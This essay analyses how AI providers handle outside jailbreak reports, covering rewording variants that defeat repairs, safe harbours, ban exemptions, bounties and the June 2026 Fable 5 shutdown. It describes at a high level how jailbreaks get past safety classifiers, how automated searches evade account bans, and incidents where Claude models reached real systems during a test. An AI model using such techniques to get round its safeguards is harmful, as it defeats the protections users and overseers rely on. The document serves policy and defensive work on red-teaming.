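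Duplicate jailbreaks are also harder to identify than duplicate software flaws. Two software reports describe the same flaw if they lead to the same faulty code, and Herr and colleagues could count duplicates because developers had already traced them. A jailbreak doesn't lead to a particular line of code. A provider will find almost no rediscovery if it counts only identical prompts as duplicates, but a great deal if it treats every role-playing prompt as one jailbreak. A more useful rule is to count two jailbreaks as the same if one repair stops both, which the provider can test by running old reports against each new repair.

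The most important difference is in the repair. Suppose a program crashes when somebody enters a name longer than 200 characters. If a programmer adds a length check, every attack that relied on long names stops working. Software repairs sometimes fail, and Ozment and Schechter had to allow for faulty ones when they dated the flaws they studied. But a correct repair removes the flaw completely, and the programmer can often see why it works.

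A blocked jailbreak usually has close variants, and Shen and colleagues made known prompts work far more often by lightly rewording them. Suppose a repair blocks each variant with probability q, independently of the others. An attacker who tries n variants gets through at least once with probability 1 − q^n. With ten variants, the attacker's chance of success is 65% if q is 0.9 and about 10% if q is 0.99.

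A count of repaired jailbreaks can therefore mislead in a way that a count of repaired software flaws usually doesn't. A provider could close 100 reports by blocking 100 wordings and be hardly any safer. Testers can help by looking for variants after each repair, but only if they still have access. Raising q from 90% to 99% may also block more honest requests, as Anthropic found when its new classifier for Fable 5 interrupted more routine coding. A software vendor can usually repair a flaw without making the program worse for legitimate users.

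## Giving honest testers a way in

Unlike someone looking for bugs in Firefox, a person who attacks ChatGPT or Claude needs an account, which the provider can close. Most providers also forbid such attacks without prior approval. A tester who has passed the identity check and pays for every request can therefore lose access while looking for failures the provider would want to know about.

### Rules that forbid testing

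*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) reports cases in which OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney suspended outside testers' accounts over research in the public interest. Midjourney, which makes an image generator, did this most often. After an artist reported that its model had a "visual plagiarism problem", the company repeatedly suspended his account without warning or explanation. It didn't refund fees, and it banned credit cards and email addresses, which made it hard to open a new account.

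Some researchers waited to see what happened to others before testing models themselves, or shared their results only with close contacts. Many tested Meta's Llama models, which they could run on their own computers without risking an account. But in the late 2025 contest, attacks on an open-weight model rarely worked on the best-defended models, so tests on Llama may reveal little about Claude. Longpre said in a talk, *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation & Red Teaming*, that researchers also fear hurting their chances of getting a job at these companies.

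This evidence is limited because Longpre and colleagues relied on informal discussions among the paper's 23 authors and their colleagues, and withheld most details of the suspensions to protect people's anonymity. Readers can't tell from the paper how common suspensions were or whether some were justified. The paper also leaves out people who were too afraid to start testing, so it may understate the problem. However, Longpre and colleagues also found that OpenAI often enforced its rules loosely.

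The paper has less evidence of lawsuits than of suspensions. Its examples of legal threats against researchers come mostly from ordinary software security. In the closest AI case, The New York Times sued OpenAI over copyright, and OpenAI then alleged that the newspaper had hacked ChatGPT.

Providers still forbid most of this testing. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November, allow users to evaluate models but not to circumvent safeguards or do "unsolicited safety testing". The rules probably allow a student to measure how often a model answers chemistry questions correctly, but probably not to keep rewording a refused question until the model answers it. OpenAI can make exceptions for specific partners, and users can appeal against penalties.

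Anthropic's *Usage Policy* bans jailbreaking without prior authorisation. Google's *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* bans manipulating a model to get round its safety filters, but Google allows exceptions for some educational, journalistic and academic uses.

Testers can't avoid these rules by going through an intermediary. OpenRouter sells access to many companies' models through one account. Its *Red Teaming* policy requires customers to get approval before they try any jailbreak, because most providers' terms don't support such testing. A customer who tests one company's model without approval risks a ban from the platform, which would cut off their access to every company's models there. OpenAI now requires such intermediaries to get its approval, which gives them another reason to police their customers.

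Some of the rules also conflict. Anthropic doesn't pay for jailbreaks under its security bug bounty, but it asks anyone who encounters one to email the details. Someone who looked for a jailbreak without authorisation would be reporting their own breach of the terms. Anthropic may never punish them, but they can't be sure of that when deciding whether to write.

### Permission to use and permission to attack

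Trusted access schemes for security professionals don't solve this problem, because they don't let users attack the model's safeguards. Under Anthropic's policy, a verified professional might be allowed to have Claude write an exploit but would still need separate authorisation to jailbreak the remaining safeguards. By contrast, a jailbreak hunter needs permission to send forbidden requests, but not to use the answers.

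Keeping the two permissions separate has practical advantages. Users with looser safeguards can't easily test the public ones, because their model already answers much of what the public version would refuse. Testers also don't need a usable answer to show that a jailbreak works, so a provider could give them a test version that shows only whether the classifier blocked a request. Someone who joined the programme intending misuse would then get no dangerous answers from it, although they could later try their jailbreak on the public model.

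This arrangement would miss failures that show up only in the answers, such as the bug that let Claude keep writing after a classifier had flagged it.

### Promises not to sue

A legal safe harbour is a company's promise not to sue people who test its system in good faith. Longpre and colleagues drafted a version in which the company waives the terms that forbid testing and agrees not to use two American laws against testers, on unauthorised computer access and on bypassing copyright protection. If somebody else sues a tester, the company makes it known that the tester acted in good faith. Testers must report flaws promptly, respect others' privacy and, where the rules require it, keep the details confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days.

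The protection covers anyone who follows the rules, including a hobbyist with a pseudonym. It requires little from the company beyond legal drafting and handling the occasional dispute. Because it depends on what a person did, a misuser can't qualify just by claiming to be a researcher after getting caught. Anthropic, for example, excludes anyone who demands payment as a condition of disclosure, which would rule out the kind of extortion ShinyHunters affiliates practise.

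A company's promise can't protect testers from criminal prosecution. Generating certain images is illegal in some countries, whatever the purpose. In 2022 the US Justice Department said it wouldn't charge people for good-faith security research. But Ilona Cohen, HackerOne's chief legal and policy officer, said in CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research* that this policy "doesn't necessarily apply to all AI research". For instance, checking whether a chatbot gives women worse financial advice may not count as security research.

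The promise is also weak if the company alone decides who acted in good faith. Longpre and colleagues objected to such wording in 2024, but Anthropic still reserved the decision for itself in its May 2026 bounty rules. In January HackerOne (2026) published a standard safe harbour for AI research that its client companies can adopt. Under its terms, the company and the researcher should try to agree on whether the research was in good faith, and fall back on common practice if they can't. The company can't withdraw the protection afterwards. But HackerOne doesn't name a referee for unresolved disputes, and companies still choose which of their systems people may test.

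### Protection from bans

A company that promises not to sue a tester can still close their account, so Longpre and colleagues also propose a technical safe harbour. Under it, the company would try not to penalise accounts used for good-faith research and would restore any it suspended by mistake.

AI companies could let universities and non-profit organisations approve testers. Each organisation would get its own API keys and be responsible for any misuse of them. The University of Michigan has played a similar role for researchers who study Meta's social media data.

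Alternatively, researchers could register their plans with the company in advance, giving their names, institution, API key, timetable and the sensitive topics they will cover. If the company's systems flagged an account, staff would look for a registration. They would check whether the researchers belong to a recognised institution, whether the requests fit the plan, and whether the researchers have broken the disclosure rules. If staff were still worried, they could suspend the account and contact the researchers' supervisor. The researchers could appeal, ideally to an independent reviewer, and should get a decision within a fixed time, such as 30 days.

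Reviewing registrations only when staff flag an account saves work. Suppose 2,000 people register, staff later flag 300 of them, and each review takes an hour. The company needs 300 hours for reviews, compared with 2,000 if it reviewed everyone in advance.

Most hobbyist jailbreakers have no institution to vouch for them, but a provider could recognise them by identifiers in their accounts and requests. Anthropic requires participants in its security bounty to open test accounts with a HackerOne email address and to include their HackerOne username in every request. A provider could use the same identifiers to exempt a jailbreaker's account from automatic bans, even if it knew the person only by a pseudonym.

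Any exemption from bans is also valuable to attackers. If accounts are banned after 20 flagged requests, an automated search that makes 330,000 of them would use up 16,500 ordinary accounts, but it could run on a single exempt one. The exemption therefore needs a limit. If the limit were 1,000 flagged requests per registration, the same search would need 330 registrations, while a hobbyist who makes 120 flagged attempts would stay well under it. Researchers who run automated attacks could apply for a higher limit and accept closer review.

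### How much access a tester needs

Research access programmes offer selected people more than the public gets, such as free credits, early versions or a view of the model's internal workings. Anthropic has worked with the British and American government institutes and with METR, an independent evaluator. OpenAI chooses outside testers for a network and assigns them to projects. CyberScoop reported that some work as little as five to ten hours a year. The provider pays for credits and for staff to vet applicants. The main danger is that someone who lies on an application or steals a tester's login will have access that the public lacks.

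How serious this danger is depends on the kind of access. Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026), in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, a report for RUSI, drew on three workshops and consultations with 39 experts in total. They use three levels of access. At level 1, testers send prompts and see the answers. At level 2, they may also see some internal data, such as the probability of each word, or retrain the model on their own examples. At level 3, they have full access to the model's parameters and training data. Some of the report's risk ratings are:

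| What the tester may do | Access level | Getting past safeguards | Theft of the model | Accidental exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Send prompts and read answers | 1 or 2 | High | Medium | Low |
| Read the model's internal workings | 2 or 3 | Medium | High | High |
| Change the model | 2 or 3 | High | Medium | Medium |

The top row is rated "high" because prompts are the main way to jailbreak a model. Anyone with an ordinary account can already send prompts, so letting testers send them doesn't add much risk. The argument for strict vetting is much stronger when testers get something the public doesn't have. In 2023, for example, Meta gave approved researchers its LLaMA model, and the full model soon appeared on a public file-sharing network.

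Hurel and colleagues recommend giving evaluators only the access their task requires, with logins that expire automatically. People who need the model's parameters could work in a secure environment from which they can't export anything. However, testers who see only prompts and answers may misjudge why a model failed. The ratings are expert judgements, some of the threats are hypothetical, and Google supported the project. Companies also have a commercial interest in keeping their models' internal workings secret, so outsiders should ask which specific risk each restriction addresses.

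### Bounties for jailbreaks

A bounty pays for results, so the provider needs to know less about the participants. However, public bounties often exclude jailbreaks. In March OpenAI (2026) launched a public safety bounty that covers attacks on AI agents and ways to evade access barriers (bans and automated-use controls), but not jailbreaks. Google also excludes jailbreaks from its AI bounty but encourages people to report them, according to SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program*.

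OpenAI's rules also leave out rare failures. An attack that hijacks somebody's agent with hidden instructions qualifies only if it works at least half the time. One that works 5% of the time doesn't, though a criminal who sent it to 1,000 vulnerable agents would hijack about 50.

Companies mostly pay for jailbreaks through private programmes. In July OpenAI (2026) turned its bounty for biological safeguards into a permanent private programme and doubled the reward for a universal jailbreak to $50,000. OpenAI asks applicants for their name, affiliation and experience, and those it accepts sign a non-disclosure agreement. Anthropic has offered up to $25,000 for universal jailbreaks on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear topics, and began that programme with people from its previous one. It has since opened a HackerOne programme for cyber jailbreaks in Fable 5.

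Secrecy makes sense for biological safeguards because a jailbreak that leaks before the company fixes it could help someone make a weapon. Doubling the reward may achieve less than admitting more people. If jailbreak hunters respond to money as weakly as the bug hunters in Sridhar and Ng's study, doubling it would bring only about 7% to 15% more valid reports.

A misuser could join a private bounty, find a jailbreak and keep it secret. The reward is a reason to report it, but other buyers might pay more. Participants might also claim several rewards for one discovery by changing the wording. Anthropic pays once for all flaws with the same underlying cause in its security bounty. The same rule would suit jailbreaks if the company can tell which ones a single fix would stop.

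### Reporting to several companies at once

A jailbreak that works on the best-defended model often works on other companies' models too. Someone who finds one currently has to report it to each company separately, under different rules. Anthropic's security bounty rules let researchers report similar flaws in other companies' systems, but forbid them to tell any third party about a flaw in Anthropic's own systems until Anthropic agrees in writing. If a similar rule covered jailbreaks, a tester could tell OpenAI that a prompt works on GPT-6 but might not be allowed to say that it also works on Claude.

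With a shared channel, he would send one report to a coordinator, who would try the jailbreak on several models and alert the companies affected. HackerOne lists *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, a paper on how outsiders should disclose flaws in general-purpose AI, among the sources for its AI safe harbour. Hurel and colleagues recommend that AI companies share information about security incidents, and suggest modelling this on the forum technology companies use to coordinate against terrorist content. Their proposal concerns threats to evaluators' access, so a channel for jailbreaks would need a broader scope.

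Anyone with a jailbreak could use such a channel. The companies would have to pay for staff to reproduce the reported jailbreaks, and agree on how long testers should keep them secret. That period would depend on how long the slowest company takes to fix them. If each of five companies independently has a 90% chance of fixing a jailbreak within 30 days, the chance that all five will have fixed it by then is 59%.

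The coordinator would also hold a collection of working jailbreaks. Someone who wanted to misuse them could try to steal the collection, or pose as a small AI company to receive the reports. The coordinator would therefore have to vet the companies that receive jailbreaks more carefully than the people who submit them.

### When "researcher" is a disguise

Critics of these remedies can point out that almost anyone can claim to be a researcher. Fraudsters already exploit the access Anthropic offers for education and security research, and a real student can have bad intentions.

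Longpre and colleagues reply that a safe harbour protects conduct, so a misuser who claims it will fail a later review. This answer works well for the promise not to sue, which gives a misuser no extra access, but less well for protection from bans, because the harm may be done before anyone reviews the account. For example, someone who has already obtained a password-stealing program has little reason to care about losing the account later.

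Protection from bans therefore works better if testers earn it in stages. Suppose new testers may make 200 flagged requests and get 1,000 more for each serious jailbreak they report. An attacker who wanted to make 330,000 flagged requests from one account would first have to report 330 jailbreaks, which the provider could then fix. Honest testers who search carefully and find nothing should also be able to earn more requests, and the provider can check their work in its own logs.

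Some providers rely on sealed test environments to keep dangerous models and their actions away from the outside world. These can fail even when every tester is honest. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) discusses three incidents in which Claude models got into real computer systems. The models were running without cyber safeguards for a test, and a mistake in an outside evaluator's setup had connected them to the internet. A sealed environment also can't stop a person from remembering a jailbreak and using it elsewhere, so it is more useful for protecting model files and containing models without safeguards than for controlling people who look for jailbreaks.

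### When companies choose their critics

Strict vetting addresses that objection but raises the opposite one, that companies will pick testers who don't embarrass them. Longpre and colleagues report a strong impression among researchers that knowing OpenAI's staff helps people get into its programmes. Some applicants to such programmes never hear back. Testers who hope for another invitation also have a reason to soften their criticism, and a non-disclosure agreement may stop them from publishing it.

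A company that wants to repair its model can learn a great deal from a friendly tester's private report, but customers and regulators who want to know whether the company's safeguards work need testers who can publish bad news. The AI Security Institute published its attack on Anthropic's and OpenAI's classifiers even though it used accounts that were exempt from bans. But the Institute is a government body with its own budget, and a freelance tester has much less protection if a company ends their access.

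Letting universities or public bodies choose the testers would help, unless the company works only with organisations it likes. A company that keeps control of the selection could still publish how many people applied, how many it accepted and how long they waited. It could also fill some places by lottery among qualified applicants, and let testers publish their findings after an agreed period.

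The table compares the remedies as companies might reasonably run them. The entries are judgements, not measurements.

| Remedy | Openness | Independence | Speed | Exposure to abuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Promise not to sue | Anyone who follows the rules | High, if the company can't judge good faith alone | Immediate | Low, since it gives no extra access |
| Protection from bans | Registered testers | High with outside reviewers, otherwise low | Fast once registered | High without a limit on flagged requests |
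| Research access programme | Selected applicants | Low if the company selects them | Slow | Grows with the depth of access |
| Public bounty | Nearly anyone, but often not for jailbreaks | Medium, since the company sets the scope | Fast to enter, slower if reports pile up | Medium, mainly from false reports |
| Private bounty | Selected applicants | Low, especially with a non-disclosure agreement | Slow to enter | Medium, since testers may keep what they find |
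| Shared reporting channel | Anyone with a finding | High if the coordinator is independent | Fast to report, slow to resolve | High if the stored jailbreaks leak |

Few of these arrangements suit a hobbyist who wants to try an idea right away. A provider could let every account make up to 200 flagged requests a month, without registration, if the user privately reports any jailbreak he finds. An attacker who needs 330,000 flagged requests within a month would then need 1,650 accounts, instead of the 16,500 he would need if the provider banned accounts after 20 flags. If each account needs only an American phone code, his cost falls from about $4,300 to $430, so the provider gives up a defence that was already cheap to beat. If a verified account costs $100, his cost falls from $1.65 million to $165,000. That loss is more serious, so a provider might reasonably keep the stricter ban for its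 most dangerous models.

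## Deciding what to do when outsiders find a jailbreak

When a tester reports a jailbreak, the provider has to decide how dangerous it is and how much to inconvenience honest users to stop it. In June 2026 Anthropic and the US government disagreed about both, and the public lost access to Fable 5 for almost three weeks.

### From launch to shutdown

Anthropic had some reason to trust Fable 5's safeguards, because participants in its pre-launch bug bounty spent over 1,000 hours without finding a universal jailbreak. But the UK's AI Security Institute needed only a few hours to get malicious answers to single questions, according to Xander Davies, who leads its red team and is quoted in SiliconANGLE's *White House forces Anthropic to disable new frontier models* (2026). After two more days, the Institute's jailbreak sometimes worked on tasks in which the model used tools over several steps.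 *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), an analysis from the Washington think tank CNAS, reports that Anthropic disclosed this result in the model's documentation.

Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public on 9 June. A well-known jailbreaker who calls himself Pliny the Liberator soon claimed to have bypassed its safeguards. Anthropic disputed this, and VPNCentral's *Anthropic Disputes Claude Fable 5 Jailbreak Claims After Pliny Posts Alleged Bypass* describes the public evidence as unsettled.

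Researchers at Amazon, which has invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic, were also testing the model. They found a jailbreak and promptly told Anthropic, according to *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026). On 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned it to White House officials during a call about something else, and they encouraged him to tell the Treasury secretary. At least five other companies called officials that evening or the next morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

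POLITICO's *Inside What Led the White House to Slap Export Controls on Anthropic* (2026) gives conflicting accounts of what happened on 12 June. Officials say they had the NSA examine Amazon's findings and then spent hours urging Anthropic to withdraw the model voluntarily. They say Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked for more time and information but promised nothing. A person close to Anthropic says that nobody asked the company to cooperate, and that the government set a 90-minute deadline and gave no details of the threat.

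The Commerce Department's letter, which arrived at 5:21 p.m., barred all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, including those who lived in the United States or worked for Anthropic. Anthropic couldn't check users' nationality, so by about 10 p.m. it had shut both models down for everyone. On 26 June the government let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the order on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day with a new safety classifier.

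### Two readings of the same report

Officials worried about the abilities that Fable 5's safeguards were holding back, because Anthropic had said that models of this class were too dangerous to release without restrictions. Amodei had compared the dangers of Anthropic's technology to those of a nuclear bomb. A senior official told POLITICO that colleagues were baffled when Amodei wouldn't withdraw a model with a known vulnerability, and another told Axios that no other company's model had reached the level of Mythos. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, said that Amodei had refused to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model, and that the administration had acted reluctantly (Tom's Hardware, *Trump adviser David Sacks says Anthropic refused to fix Fable 5 jailbreak*).

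Anthropic replied that the technique had revealed only a few minor flaws that were already known. The company later tested other models on the same material, and several weaker ones found the same flaws. In one case Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw, and all eight models Anthropic tried could do the same.

Anthropic also objected to the government's standard. It argued that every safeguard in the industry is open to narrow jailbreaks, so a rule that any such jailbreak justifies withdrawal would stop nearly all new releases. Part of this objection has mathematical support. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* describes a proof by Apostol Vassilev, a scientist at NIST, that no finite set of guardrails can withstand every hostile prompt.

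The best outside account comes from Katie Moussouris, who designed some of the first bug bounties and sits on a Commerce Department advisory committee. Anthropic showed her Amazon's paper and asked for her opinion. She said Anthropic wasn't paying her, according to an article in The Atlantic that Willison quotes.

In Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, Moussouris explains that the researchers gave Fable 5 open-source code with published flaws and new code with flaws they had planted. The model refused to review the code for security issues but agreed to fix it. The researchers then took several manual steps to turn its output into scripts that tested the repairs. She considers this ordinary defensive work that every capable model should do.

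Her account and Anthropic's tests are good evidence that the answers in Amazon's paper gave attackers little they couldn't get elsewhere. They are weaker evidence of what the same request would have produced when applied to harder code. Testing with known flaws is a sensible way to check whether a safeguard fails, but it can't show whether the model would have found flaws that no other model can find. Anthropic says the technique exposed no such ability. The NSA may have disagreed, but the government published neither its order nor its reasons, as Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* pointed out at the time.

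The jailbreak may not have been the only reason for the order. *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (Albergotti, 2026) cites a source who said the White House acted partly because it suspected that a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. Officials had threatened export controls over foreign access to that model a couple of weeks earlier, according to Axios' *They screwed us* (2026). A source close to Anthropic told Herrera and Nolan that the company had quickly cut off a telecommunications firm when the government asked. Anthropic was also suing the government, which had labelled it a supply chain risk after a dispute over military use of its models. Sacks said these earlier disputes had nothing to do with the order.

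### A scale for severity

When Fable 5 returned, Anthropic proposed a scale for rating jailbreaks that unlock help with cyberattacks, so that companies and governments could discuss them in the same terms. It is drafting the scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. Anthropic's draft has four criteria:

| Criterion | Scores low if | Scores high if |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain: how far the jailbreak takes attackers beyond the tools they already have | Other available tools can do the same | It produces expert-level work or greatly speeds up experts |
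| Breadth: how many kinds of attack it helps with | It works on a single flaw | It works on many targets and techniques |
| Ease of weaponisation: how little effort turns the technique into an attack | It takes skilled prompting and many retries | It works on the first or second try |
| Discoverability: how easily attackers can get the technique | Finding it takes months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter keeps it secret | It is public, or so easy to find that it might as well be |

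Reviewers add the four scores to get a level from 0 (informational) to 4 (critical), and each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. If the capability gain is zero, the jailbreak gets level 0. Otherwise, reviewers can raise the calculated level, for instance when no fix is likely soon, but they can't lower it. *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026) gives two of Anthropic's examples. A publicly shared prompt that disables safeguards for many kinds of attack is level 4, and an attack that appears in common tutorials is level 0.

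The next table applies the criteria to Amazon's finding. The scores are the writer's own reading, not a rating by Anthropic or the government.

| Criterion | Score | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Zero | Weaker models produced the same results |
| Breadth | Low | It revealed several flaws but helped with only one kind of task |
| Ease of weaponisation | Low to medium | The request was simple, but the scripts took several manual steps |
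| Discoverability | High | Programmers ask models to fix code every day |

On this reading, the finding is level 0 because the capability gain is zero. If the same request had revealed serious flaws that other models miss, the other three scores would also have counted, and the discoverability score would have been debatable. Amazon reported the technique privately, which suggests a low score, but attackers could easily have made the same request without seeing Amazon's paper.

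Capability gain also depends on when reviewers measure it. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a flaw in a free logging component that let attackers run their own code on other people's servers. It became public in December 2021. If somebody had jailbroken a model that month and got it to find Log4Shell when no other tool could, the capability gain would have been large. If the technique worked only on that flaw, it would have scored zero for breadth, but reviewers could have raised the level because the flaw was new, critical and present in widely used software. Today every scanner detects Log4Shell, so the same answer gives attackers nothing new and is level 0.

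This is a sensible way to set priorities, since blocking an answer that anyone can get elsewhere protects almost nobody. But if five companies' models give the same dangerous answer, each company can point to the other four and rate its own jailbreak at zero. The scale could avoid this by comparing a jailbreak only with tools that nobody can withdraw, such as open-weight models. Amazon's finding would probably still score zero, because the models that matched Fable 5 included Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, which security experts described as open source.

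Resilient Cyber compares the proposal to CVSS, the standard severity score for software flaws. The US cybersecurity agency CISA no longer bases federal repair deadlines on that score, which doesn't account for whether anyone is exploiting a flaw or what the affected system does. Jailbreak scores could have the same weakness. A jailbreak of a customer service chatbot is much less dangerous than the same jailbreak of an agent that controls a company's servers. Resilient Cyber also doubts that people will trust a scale owned by the companies whose models it rates, and would prefer that an independent standards body run it. Unlike most software vendors, an AI provider can search its own records to see whether anyone has used the jailbreak.

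CNAS proposes different criteria, including depth, meaning whether a jailbreak works for a single question, a longer conversation or a long task the model does on its own. The depth criterion would have captured the AI Security Institute's progress from single questions to tool use, which Anthropic's criteria cover only indirectly. CNAS also wants the NSA and CAISI, the Commerce Department's AI testing centre, to reproduce each reported jailbreak and try it on other companies' models before the government decides how to respond. A public result from such a test in June might have settled whether Fable 5's answers were unusual.

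### Choosing a response

A provider can fix a jailbreak quietly, which doesn't alert attackers and hardly disturbs users. The main drawback is that other companies don't learn about the jailbreak. CERT/CC, a centre that coordinates reports of software flaws, published a notice about two low-severity jailbreaks and listed ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and several other services as vulnerable to one of them. If one company had quietly fixed that jailbreak, the others would have remained exposed.

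Secrecy can also make users lose trust in a provider. The day after Fable 5's launch, Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic had apologised for how it had set up safeguards on work to develop advanced AI models, and would make those safeguards visible to users.

Blocking more widely is faster than finding a precise fix, but it also blocks more requests from honest users. Anthropic's new classifier, for example, interrupts more routine coding than the old one did. Anthropic tells users when this happens and passes the request to Opus 4.8, so they get a weaker model's answer rather than none.

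Anthropic hasn't said how many more harmless requests the new classifier blocks. Suppose Fable 5 receives ten million coding requests a day and the classifier wrongly blocks one more in every 200. That would interrupt 50,000 harmless requests a day. If the classifier also stopped ten attackers a day, it would interrupt 5,000 harmless requests for each one. The provider can narrow the block later, once it can better distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones. Anthropic did this with Fable 5's biology classifier, and *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* reports that it now blocks many fewer harmless requests than at launch.

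Suspending some users works well if the provider can tell which ones are hostile, but searching its records for the jailbreak will also turn up the testers who reported it. The government ordered this kind of suspension but selected people by nationality, which is a poor guide to intent. If Anthropic had been able to carry out the order exactly, a British hospital would have lost Fable 5 and an American ransomware gang could have kept it. The verification tiers that Anthropic introduced in October would give it a better basis for restricting security work.

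Withdrawing the model stops every jailbreak, including those nobody has reported, but it also stops all legitimate use. The British MP Tom Tugendhat complained that dozens of hospitals and companies had lost access overnight, according to SiliconANGLE. SC Media's *100-plus cyber leaders, experts urge feds not to block Fable access* reports that more than 100 security leaders and other experts asked the government to lift the order because defenders needed such models to repair their code. Withdrawal also interrupts honest testing, so undiscovered flaws will still be there when the model returns.

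Publishing the jailbreak lets outsiders check how serious it is and helps other companies protect themselves, but attackers can read it too. A provider can reduce that risk by publishing a description and a severity score without the prompt. In June, both sides asked the public to trust their judgement of a paper that few outsiders had read.

A simple calculation can help a provider choose between waiting for a precise fix, blocking more widely and withdrawing the model. Suppose the jailbreak causes expected harm of h per day if the provider leaves the model as it is. A wider block stops 90% of the harm but costs honest users $500,000 a day in interrupted work. Withdrawal stops all of it but costs $5 million a day. (These figures are invented.)

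| Response until a precise fix is ready | Cost per day |
|---|---|
| Leave the model as it is | h |
| Block more widely | 0.1h + $500,000 |
| Withdraw the model | $5 million |

The wider block is the cheapest choice if h is between about $560,000 and $45 million. Waiting for the precise fix is better below that range, and withdrawing the model is better above it.

Because h is an average over everything that might happen, a small chance of disaster can dominate it. A 1% chance that the jailbreak leads to $5 billion of damage a day makes h at least $50 million, which is enough to justify withdrawal. Anthropic had tested the evidence and thought the danger was small, but officials who couldn't rule out a disaster could do the same calculation and reach the opposite decision. The two sides also had different incentives, since Anthropic would lose revenue from a withdrawal, while officials would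 get much of the blame for an attack.

For the most severe jailbreaks, Anthropic has promised to start deploying temporary protections as soon as it confirms how serious they are. It is also setting up a team to monitor the main reporting channels around the clock.

### How penalties affect reporting

One of those channels could be Anthropic's HackerOne programme for cyber jailbreaks in Fable 5. Anthropic didn't name a reward when it announced the programme. Techniques that only reveal Claude's system prompt, the standing instructions Anthropic gives it, don't count as cyber jailbreaks, and Anthropic already publishes those instructions.

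A provider has less reason to run such a programme if a report can get its product shut down. Suppose each report saves the provider $100,000 by letting it fix a jailbreak early, and a shutdown costs it $95 million. If more than about one report in 950 leads to a shutdown, the provider loses money by inviting reports. It might then narrow the scope of its bounty, answer slowly or make testers sign non-disclosure agreements.

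However, discouraging testing doesn't remove a model's jailbreaks, and somebody else may report one to the government. A provider that expects this has a reason to find jailbreaks first, to avoid a shutdown. Anthropic responded to the order by opening the new programme, offering the government earlier access to its models and promising to tell officials quickly about significant jailbreaks. It announced these measures on the day the government lifted the order, so its response may not show what a company would do under less pressure.

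Testers may also hesitate to report jailbreaks, because a researcher who wants one flaw fixed may not want millions of people, including herself, to lose the model. An Amazon engineer told Herrera and Nolan that employees were joking that their company had "snitched" on Anthropic, while others regretted never having had a chance to use Fable 5. These remarks suggest that reporting can bring social disapproval, but they are very weak evidence that anyone will report less. There seems to be no study of how penalties on AI providers affect the number of jailbreaks people report.

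Severe penalties could also encourage bad-faith reports. A company could hurt a competitor by taking a narrow jailbreak straight to officials and exaggerating it. No public evidence shows that any company that called the government in June did this.

A government could reduce all of these problems by penalising providers for hiding a severe jailbreak or failing to contain it in time, rather than for having one. A provider that reported a jailbreak honestly would then get a deadline to contain it instead of risking an immediate shutdown. One person familiar with the government's thinking described the June order in similar terms, telling Axios it would never have happened if Anthropic had moved to fix the problem or pause access.

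Anthropic's side describes a 90-minute deadline, which is too short to train and test a new classifier. Anthropic's classifier took about two weeks of work with the government and other partners. A workable rule could require a temporary wider block within hours and allow a few weeks for the precise fix.

The Fable 5 case can't show that a narrow jailbreak alone would get another company's model shut down, because officials had other complaints about Anthropic. The public had the model for only three days, which was too short to show how dangerous the jailbreak would have been if Fable 5 had stayed online. It's also unclear whether the order made testers less willing to report, because Anthropic opened its HackerOne programme for Fable 5 only afterwards and has no earlier count to compare. OpenAI and Google could look for such an effect by comparing how many jailbreaks outsiders reported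 to them before and after June, though they would have to allow for new models that attracted more testers.

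## Choosing the whole set of barriers: a worked example

A provider has to set most of its barriers before anyone reports a jailbreak, and it has to set them together. A rate limit does little if extra accounts are cheap, and a strict identity check does less damage if testers have another way in. A sensible order is:

1. Name the harm.
2. Ask what an attacker could do without this model.
3. Estimate the hostile and honest users.
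4. Choose the barrier with the best selectivity.
5. Open a separate way in for testers.
6. Decide what to measure and set a review date.

In the first step, the provider should name the attackers, the victims and the capability, such as criminals breaking into companies with exploits that the model wrote. "Misuse" is too vague, because making accounts expensive helps against mass fraud but hardly against someone who needs only one account to break into a hospital.

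### What attackers can do without the model

A barrier can prevent only the harm that depends on the model. Suppose criminals would carry out 400 break-ins a year with a model, but would have managed 240 of them with some other tool. Even a perfect barrier then prevents only 160. In general, the most that any barrier can prevent is

harm done with the model × (1 − share that would happen anyway)

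The other tool might be an open-weight model, another company's model or ordinary hacking software. Resold access to the provider's own model is a way around the barrier, so the provider should count it only in step four, when it estimates how much hostile use the barrier stops. Counting it here as well would make the barrier look worse than it is.

There is recent evidence that attackers use such substitutes. In November 2026 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) said it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. The attackers used agentic offensive frameworks, programs that let a language model find and exploit weaknesses with little human help. *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the attackers combined these frameworks with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers".

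The attackers exploited only familiar weaknesses. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports the agency's view that the frameworks add speed, thoroughness and low cost rather than new abilities. They are also noisy, which helps defenders notice them.

The NCSC's statement shows that attackers have substitutes, but not how many of them tried a closed model first, so it can't show that access barriers made anyone switch. It also doesn't give separate numbers for attackers who used open models and those who used resellers. A provider can look for resellers among its own accounts, but it can do nothing about a model that runs on a criminal's computer.

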